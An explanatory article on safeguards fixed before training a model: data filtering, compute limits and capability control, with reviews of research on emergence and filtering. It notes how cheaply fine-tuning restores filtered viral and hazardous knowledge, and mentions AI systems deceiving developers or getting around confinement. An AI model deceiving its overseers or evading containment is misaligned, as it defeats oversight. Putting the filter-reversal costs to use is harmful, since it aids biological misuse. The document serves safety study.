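# Capability-Independent Safeguards: Controls on AI Models That Can Be Fixed Before Training

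## The argument that a trained network cannot be foreseen, and the controls offered in reply

A capability-independent safeguard is a control on an AI model that is set before training and applies whatever capabilities the model develops. The main ones are leaving hazardous material out of the training data, limiting the computing power used for training, restricting what the model can access, protecting the model from theft, and releasing it in stages.

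Interest in capability-independent safeguards comes largely from an argument against reviewing AI systems in advance. According to this argument, nobody can predict before training what a neural network will do, so a hazard review at that stage is pointless, and developers have to build the network and test it. The five controls are a possible reply because none of them appears to require such a prediction.

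### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, at present usually a large language model that can also use software tools. It is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers (the weights) and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Engineers choose the procedure, but training sets the weights by making many small adjustments to improve the outputs by some measure. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

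Developers build a model in stages, though *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the stages often overlap and that different developers sometimes carry out different ones. Developers and data workers first collect material from across the internet, then clean and filter it to remove duplicates, harmful content and sometimes examples containing dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the next and longest stage, the model learns to predict this material one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Pretraining takes very large amounts of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

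After that, the developer usually adds reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, often using a command line or a web browser, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer, and sometimes outsiders, then test the model. The developer can release it as an online service or, for an open-weight model, publish the weights for anyone to download.

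| Stage | Controls that act there |
| --- | --- |
| Data collection | Leaving hazardous material out |
| Pretraining | Limit on compute; protection of the weights, from the first saved copy on |
| Reinforcement learning | Limits on compute and on what the model can reach; protection of the weights |
| Testing | Limits on what the model can reach; protection of the weights |
| Release and use | Staged release; limits on what the model can reach; protection of any weights the developer keeps private |

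A developer can settle on all five before the first stage begins, even where the control only starts to matter months later.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the unpredictability argument looks like this:

1. Training, and not a designer's specification, determines what a neural network can do.
2. Before training, no available method tells anyone which specific abilities a given network will have.
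3. A review of a system's hazards has to start from what the system can do.
4. Therefore a hazard review before training has nothing to work on, and the only way to learn a network's hazards is to build it and test it.

Almost nobody disputes that training determines a network's abilities. Most of the literature is about whether anyone can forecast them, which is an empirical question. The five controls give reason to doubt the seemingly obvious claim that a review has to start from what the system can do.

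### How much anyone can forecast

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave the best-known statement of the empirical part. Writing at the AI company Anthropic, they pointed to an odd combination. A model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text, falls with scale so regularly that researchers fit laws to it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the form most people use:

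$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights), $d$ is the amount of training data, $\epsilon$ is the loss that remains however large $p$ and $d$ become, and the other Greek letters are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Compute is proportional to $p$ times $d$, so a developer with a known budget can estimate a run's loss before starting it.

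Particular abilities can improve abruptly as models get larger. Ganguli and colleagues cite three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Versions under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can jump while the average changes smoothly.

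Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. One of their examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without any such redesign, which showed that the change was unnecessary. Wei and colleagues also warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data may produce it with less compute.

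The reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose the chance of getting a single token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters $N$. If a task needs $L$ tokens in a row and gives no credit for a partly right answer, then (treating the tokens as independent, which is only roughly true)

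$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L}, \qquad c>0,\ \alpha<0.$$

The expression in the brackets is the chance of getting one token right. With five tokens, a 50% chance per token gives 3% accuracy, 90% gives 59%, and 99% gives 95%. As the chance per token improves steadily, accuracy therefore stays low for a long time and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they kept the model's answers but counted wrong tokens instead of wrong sums, the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

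This is a good argument about curves, but it is probably less useful to a hazard reviewer than it first seems, because many hazards are all-or-nothing. A computer intrusion with one wrong step in ten usually fails. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), makes a related criticism of the gentler metric. A model that answers 2724 where the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The smooth curve could give early warning if somebody measures the small improvements in small models and knows how they convert into success at the whole task. Wei and colleagues had already looked for such a warning. They found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not use this to predict where the jump would come.

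A continuous score does not always restore predictability either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how each step in calculating a multiple-choice score affects its correlation with training compute. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives to the right answer among everything it could have written. On one science exam, this probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the right answer with the three or so wrong ones on offer reduced that share to 40%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how much probability the model will give each wrong answer, and no scaling law covers that yet.

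In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often the forecasts work by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, it got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret or improved suddenly. Some tasks that scaled predictably in one laboratory's setup scaled erratically in another's. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that these results describe current practice, which may improve.

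Some of the unpredictability seems to come from chance. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Zhao and others trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes, varying the random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs split into those that learned the task and those that failed, and the probability of success rose smoothly with scale. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces the sudden gains to the moment when a network learns which earlier words to use for the task, based on models of up to 410 million parameters with ten starting points each. Nobody has trained hundreds of frontier models to check whether the same holds for them. If it does, a forecaster could at best estimate the probability that a developer's single training run will produce a given capability.

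Other evidence suggests that some aspects of a trained network can be predicted. Sun and Wang, whose 2025 study the same survey covers, compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities if the data stay the same, although those capabilities can be hard to know in advance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists many newer methods, including one that predicts loss at about twenty times the compute of the runs it is based on. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) monitored 30 small language models for an internal component that appears before the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The component gave a median of 975 training steps' notice, about 15% of the run, and the predicted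 intervals were correct for all 15 runs held back for checking. However, this forecast is made during training, and it works for an ability whose precursor researchers already know.

Most of this work also covers only pretraining, which leaves out reinforcement learning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which later training changed performance substantially, so that models with similar pretraining compute performed very differently.

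So the second premise is too strong as written, but correcting it doesn't help a reviewer much. Developers can forecast loss well and can sometimes forecast scores on a named task. They can't forecast an ability that nobody thought to name, because every method above extrapolates from test results.

That last limit also weakens the argument's own remedy of building a model and testing it, because testers find only what they think to ask about. Ganguli and colleagues stress that a model accepts input on any subject, so its makers may not know most of its abilities even after training. Their example is AI Dungeon, a game built on a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that made it discuss whatever they liked.

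### What a developer can fix without a forecast

One response is to forecast as well as possible and act on the result, though the accuracy of the forecasts limits how well this can work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends that developers study weaker models before a large run, try to predict what the run will produce, and delay it if they find warning signs. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases a licensing scheme on the same idea. An applicant projects the model's capabilities, and the projection determines which safety measures must be in place when training starts, with a buffer for abilities somewhat beyond those expected. The applicant pays for unnecessary measures if the projection is too high and risks a halt in training if it is too low.

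The five controls are a reply to the argument's inference and leave the forecasting problem unsolved. Even if nobody can predict the network's behaviour, people may still be able to fix something useful in advance. To rule this out, the argument needs the further assumption that every useful control depends on predicting behaviour, which is plainly false.

A developer knows a great deal before training begins. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what companies could disclose at that point: the dates of the run, the expected compute, a description of the pretraining data (including how much of it is biological sequence data), the location of the computing cluster, its physical, personnel and cyber security, and who will test the model and for how long. He argues that companies already have this information. He also lists expected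 capability, but grants that perfect prediction is impossible and surprises happen. The developer decides most of the other items, so it can also restrict them. A control can act on the inputs to training (data and compute), on the model's reach (its tools, permissions and network connections), or on exposure (who can copy the weights, and how many people use the model before anyone knows it well). For example, an operator can deny a model a network connection without knowing what the model would have done with it.

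A defender of the unpredictability argument can reasonably reply that someone must still decide which data are hazardous, how much compute is too much, and what the closed environment has to withstand, and that each decision seems to require a forecast. This reply does not establish the original conclusion, since a rough, general estimate is very different from a prediction of one network's abilities. It does show that "needs no forecast" combines several claims.

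The idea is older than large language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided ways of making a very intelligent machine safe into motivation selection, which shapes the machine's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Capability control included boxing (confining the system physically and restricting its communication with the outside), stunting (giving it slow hardware, little memory or little information), incentives, and tripwires, which are tests that shut the system down when they detect signs of danger. Limits on reach derive from boxing, and limits on data and compute derive from stunting. Bostrom considered capability control a temporary and auxiliary measure, because a permanently confined system is of little use and a sufficiently intelligent one may find a way around its limits. However, he was writing about superintelligence,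 and several of the five controls have the more modest aim of stopping people from stealing or misusing a model.

Bostrom lists boxing and tripwires under one heading, but boxing is in place from the start, while a tripwire does nothing until a test finds something. The modern version of the tripwire is the capability-triggered safeguard, a control that is required only when tests show that a model has reached a stated capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately after it, and the big developers' own safety frameworks mostly tie their strongest measures to such test results. This means developers don't have to put heavy protections on harmless models, but it also means that safety depends on someone having listed the right capability and run a test that detects it in time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier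 Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for identifying unknown risks, because the framework had no procedure for finding dangers outside the listed areas before release.

A building has both sorts of safeguard. A sprinkler head opens when the air around it reaches a set temperature, while a fire door is in place from the day the builders hang it. The fire door shows why "needs no forecast" has to be split into three questions.

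Is it possible to choose a control without knowing what the model can do? An architect can easily do this with a fire door, placing it in a corridor without knowing what will burn, when it will burn, or whether there will be a fire at all.

**Can a control's strictness be set without foreseeing what the network will do?** An architect has to choose a fire door's rating, such as 30 or 60 minutes. That choice requires an estimate, but only of how fires usually develop in that kind of building, which can be drawn from a long record of past fires.

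A control fixed before training may not hold against everything the model can do, just as a 60-minute fire door will not stop a fire that burns for three hours. A control also fails if somebody disables it, as a fire door does when it is wedged open.

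## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Data filtering comes earliest of the five controls. Before pretraining, a developer searches the collected text for material on a hazardous subject and deletes it, so that the model has little to learn the subject from. The usual alternative is to train on everything and then teach the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training with a short round of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), because the model still has the hazardous knowledge.

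*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of filtering, by researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It examines whether a model that never learned a subject is harder to turn to harmful use than one that developers try to make safe afterwards.

### How a filter works

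The developer first has to define the hazardous subject, in practice by using examples. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 scientific papers that experts had collected for WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The papers are fairly harmless, but they cover subjects close to the dangerous ones and substitute for material that nobody wants to circulate. Another 66,360 papers on general biology served as examples of what to keep.

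A pretraining corpus is too big to check every document carefully (the researchers' corpus had about 410 million in the main phase), so the next step is a screen that takes little compute. A language model picked technical terms out of the hazardous papers, and the researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers. This left a list of 6,178 terms, and a simple program searched every document for them. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the corpus with no further check.

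A word list can flag a hospital leaflet on vaccines as well as a weapons paper, so the flagged documents go to a classifier, a small neural network that estimates the probability that each one is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labelled documents. Some were scientific papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because hazardous knowledge on the web doesn't always appear in the form of a scientific paper. The developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

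The developer must then train a model from scratch on what remains, because nobody has a reliable way to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took only 0.83% as much compute as the training run. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI.

### Missed documents and lost ones

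A filter can miss hazardous documents and delete useful ones. Its recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of deleted documents that were hazardous. Raising one usually lowers the other.

Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. The 1% share is invented, but the figures for the word list are roughly real. In a test, the list made by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the hazardous documents, and it flagged 8.42% of their pretraining corpus. In the example, the list flags 84,200 documents, including 9,800 of the hazardous ones. The developer can delete all the flagged documents or pass them to a classifier. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the hazardous documents it reads and wrongly rejects 10% of the harmless ones, figures that are also invented.

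| | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word list alone | 200 | 74,400 |
| Word list, then classifier | 1,180 | 7,440 |

The classifier saves about 67,000 useful documents but lets through another 980 hazardous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a model learns from those 980 documents, which testing the filter alone can't show. Changing the classifier's threshold involves the same kind of trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at about 0.01, which removed about 5% of the documents used in the final phase of training. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 2%.

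The number of hazardous documents missed also grows with the corpus. If 1% of the 410 million documents were hazardous, a word list with 98% recall would leave about 82,000 of them in.

### What happened to the filtered models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and question-and-answer text. This was only enough training for the unfiltered version to answer about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so the models were weak compared with commercial ones. For one filtered version, the researchers filtered the data in both phases with the word list alone. For another, they added the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share of documents deleted in that phase from 9.4% to 5%.

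O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix flaws in the WMDP test. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models got more than half of the answers right without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also used a stricter method that never shows the model the possible answers side by side, and instead compares the probability it assigns to each one separately.

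| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

On the stricter test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of that lead may come from skill at taking such tests. General performance hardly changed. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is probably due to chance in that run.

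O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge the filter had kept out. They trained the filtered models on the same hazardous papers that had defined the filter, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of those safeguards.

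O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not very many. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the tokens the model was trained on, and someone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter costs under $100 if a suitable dataset is available. Obtaining the dataset may be the main obstacle, since WMDP cost over $200,000 to make and O'Brien and colleagues expect a truly dangerous collection to be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be to reverse the filter.

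The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method of further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, but its effect quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores didn't change. This is a practical advantage because businesses often fine-tune models on their own documents and don't want to remove a safeguard by accident. Models with both protections were better than models with either one alone at resisting prompts that contained worked examples and direct manipulation of their internal activity.

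O'Brien and colleagues also added deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

The most important weakness is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information given to it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

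O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a single abstract but weaker for a model that can search the web by itself, read a hundred papers and explain how they fit together.

### Filtering at the AI companies

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with a filter that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without. The filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on general knowledge, science, programming and prose did not drop significantly.

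Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers on labelled documents, and the best was a large language model with written instructions on what to flag. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions. They suspect that the labelled documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy on sample documents alone, and may have to train models on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

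The result is modest, and even the unfiltered model scored less than nine percentage points above chance. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work.

There is little evidence from widely used models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares two OpenAI models of similar general ability: gpt-oss, an open-weight model with less biology in its training data, and o4-mini, which did not have that reduction. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests, but gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would suggest. They concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. More hopefully, they added that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the missing biology knowledge.

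It's hard to say why the filter made so little difference, because companies publish few details. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several developers who mention filtering and found that none gave a precise account of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the effect. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, as saying of the big companies that "they could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

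### Removing words instead of documents

Hazardous material often takes up only a few sentences of an otherwise useful document. Filtering whole documents therefore means either losing useful text or leaving hazardous sentences in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on English documents, which still learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

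Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens. In one version, the unwanted tokens stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

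They measured the damage in compute. If a model trained on filtered data with compute $C$ ends up with loss $\mathcal{L}$ on medical text, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with much less compute $C_0(\mathcal{L})$, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(\mathcal{L})}.$$

For the largest model, deleting whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times, and replacing tokens gave more than 7,000. With tokens replaced, the model was about as capable in medicine as an ordinary one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the models span about two orders of magnitude of compute and 7,000 is nearly four, so the calculation probably extends the curve well below the smallest model. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, and that result doesn't depend on the curve.

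The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the control would have to work on far larger models. Resistance to fine-tuning was less impressive. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. At the largest size, restoring the lost medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after erasure. For document filtering the ratio was only 1.5, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over the safeguards they tested. The two teams used different subjects, models and rival methods, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap.

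Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, despite a common worry that it won't recognise the subject. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token replacement refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other questions. They think it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. But the model trained without medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

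Filtering depends on good labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding random errors quickly made the filter less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text. A large enough model can partly recover that loss from the text that remains.

### Biological models trained without viral sequences

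Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Because such models might also help someone alter a virus, some developers have left some or all viruses out of the training data. *Protein Set Transformer* cites Evo, a DNA model trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and ESM3-open, a protein model trained without viral sequences. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the exclusion weakened the later Evo 2 model's predictions for human viruses, as its developers had intended.

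Biology should be a favourable case for filtering because sequence databases record which organism each entry came from, so the developer doesn't need a classifier to guess what a document is about. The difficulty comes after release, since nearly all models trained on these sequences are open-weight and small enough to fine-tune with little compute.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could teach Evo 2 what had been left out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on some viruses, then tested how well it predicted the sequences of a related species left out of the fine-tuning data. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, it predicted them as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a kind it had seen in pretraining. But on more distantly related viruses, its predictions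 improved only partially after a thousand steps in one case, and did not improve significantly after two thousand in another.

For predictions about mutations, Wei, Che and colleagues measured the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still low but close to the score of a protein model whose developers had excluded nothing. They also fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity, using a few thousand labelled examples and leaving the weights unchanged. This too gave predictions comparable to those of an unfiltered model, so the filtered model already had some of the ability despite the missing data.

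These tests didn't compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, made this kind of comparison in October 2026. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As with medicine, the gap on viral proteins widened with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it, while correlation on other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

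The effect was very uneven across virus families, which the average does not show. A single family accounted for about 77% of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that predictions about mutations had become worse. Performance tended to fall most on families that the unfiltered model predicted well, which makes sense because there was more to lose. Because the effect is so uneven, a developer can exclude every virus from the training data and still have no assurance about any particular one.

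Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. This took between $47 and $79 of computer time for the largest model, and smaller models cost less. Assembling a dataset, the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues were counting on for text, is hardly an obstacle here because public databases contain virus sequences.

### What a filter cannot separate out

A model may work out a missing fact from the facts that remain. For example, if a training set never names a city but gives its distance from dozens of others, a reader with a map could identify it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models can make such inferences. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five datasets, each of which only implied some piece of information. Afterwards, the models could state that information without writing out any reasoning, sometimes in cases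 where showing them the examples in a prompt had failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

Both models are now old, and if the ability improves as models do, today's models should be better at it. But the tasks were artificial, and the researchers called for more realistic ones. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not reconstruct the missing biology to any useful extent, though they were small. Wei, Che and colleagues perhaps came closest to a realistic case. They drew predictions about viruses from a model trained without data on them, though they needed labelled examples to do it.

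Advanced virology comes from a fairly small set of specialised papers, but some dangerous abilities have no separate body of text behind them. Hacking, for example, relies on programming, networking and skill at finding mistakes, which a model also needs to write and repair software. Removing everything that contributes to hacking would leave a model that is poor at programming. Filtering text would also not be enough, because reinforcement learning lets a model practise these skills directly. A model that spends months finding and fixing bugs learns a good deal about exploiting them.

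Rathi and Radford see a general problem in that their classifier identifies text about a subject, while the aim is to remove text that builds an ability, and these aren't always the same text.

Deception is even harder to filter out. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers. This might well keep a model from learning some specific tricks, but it could still learn how people mislead each other from novels, court cases and accounts of poker games. Filtering out toxic language has had discouraging results too. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour, and their own tests of one such model found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few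 documents, but fails for tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

Companies that publish weights have reason to want filtering to work. Thinking Machines Lab, which released two open-weight models in 2026, hopes to reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, either by selecting the pretraining data or by later training. But in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) it calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". The document's main example of danger is computer hacking, which probably depends little on specialised knowledge.

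### The three questions

A developer can decide to filter training data without forecasting the model's capabilities. The decision requires a list of hazards, which people can draw up from what they know about the world. Part of that list already exists. The training data for ESM3-open excluded "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates as especially dangerous, and the government's list of them is older than any language model. But a filter won't remove material about a hazard that nobody listed. O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier to find biological hazards and used papers on offensive cybersecurity as examples of harmless text. That was right for their experiment, but it shows how narrow such a filter can be.

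Deciding how strict the filter should be is harder. A developer can easily adopt a fixed rule in advance, such as deleting any document with two terms from the list. Whether the rule is strict enough depends on how much a model can learn from what slips through, which varies from model to model. So far filtering has held larger models back more, but the largest model in these comparisons, from a study that Maiwald and colleagues cite, had only 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of missed examples. It is safer to delete far more than seems necessary, and this is practical for a narrow subject. O'Brien and colleagues deleted more than 8% of their documents with little effect on general tests.

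How much protection a filter gives depends on the model's capabilities. The better a model is at learning from a few examples, using search tools and drawing inferences, the less it matters what its developer left out of the training data. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help with a capable model, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous request, giving the developer's monitoring software more text in which to detect it. This benefit lasts only while the developer runs the model. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can switch off the monitoring and supply the missing documents, and a developer who has published the weights cannot take them back.

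## Limits on training compute

Filtering requires someone to list the hazardous subjects. A limit on training compute needs no such list, because it restricts how much computation a developer may use to train a model, regardless of what the model learns. Governments already use compute thresholds to decide which developers must report on safety. Some researchers want to go further and forbid training runs above a certain size.

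### Counting the operations

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. To predict one token, a network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. The compute for a whole run is therefore roughly

$$C \approx 6\,p\,d$$

where $C$ is in FLOP and, as in the scaling law for loss, $p$ is the number of parameters and $d$ the number of training tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

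$$C \approx 6 \times (10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}.$$

This is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Another two trillion tokens would take the model over it.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and $p$ then counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

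An outsider who doesn't know $p$ or $d$ can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, 95 days of training comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guess about average speed could easily be off by a third or so, but that matters little unless the model is close to a threshold.

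### Thresholds and caps

A developer may still train a model above a compute threshold, but takes on additional duties by doing so. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

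Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a stronger version in an essay of June 2026. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he wants outside testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model's release based on the results, so the compute threshold would determine only which models must be tested.

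People can disagree about where to set a compute threshold even when nobody proposes to ban anything. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science advisory council, claims that Anthropic's lobbyists want a federal law to apply from 10²⁵ FLOP. Sacks is a critic, and no public text of the bill confirms his claim. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that sides with him, puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher. Sacks says the lower figure would cover small companies, including any start-up that fine-tunes a large open-weight model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a possible answer to this concern. They give a company that modifies someone else's model the duties of its developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

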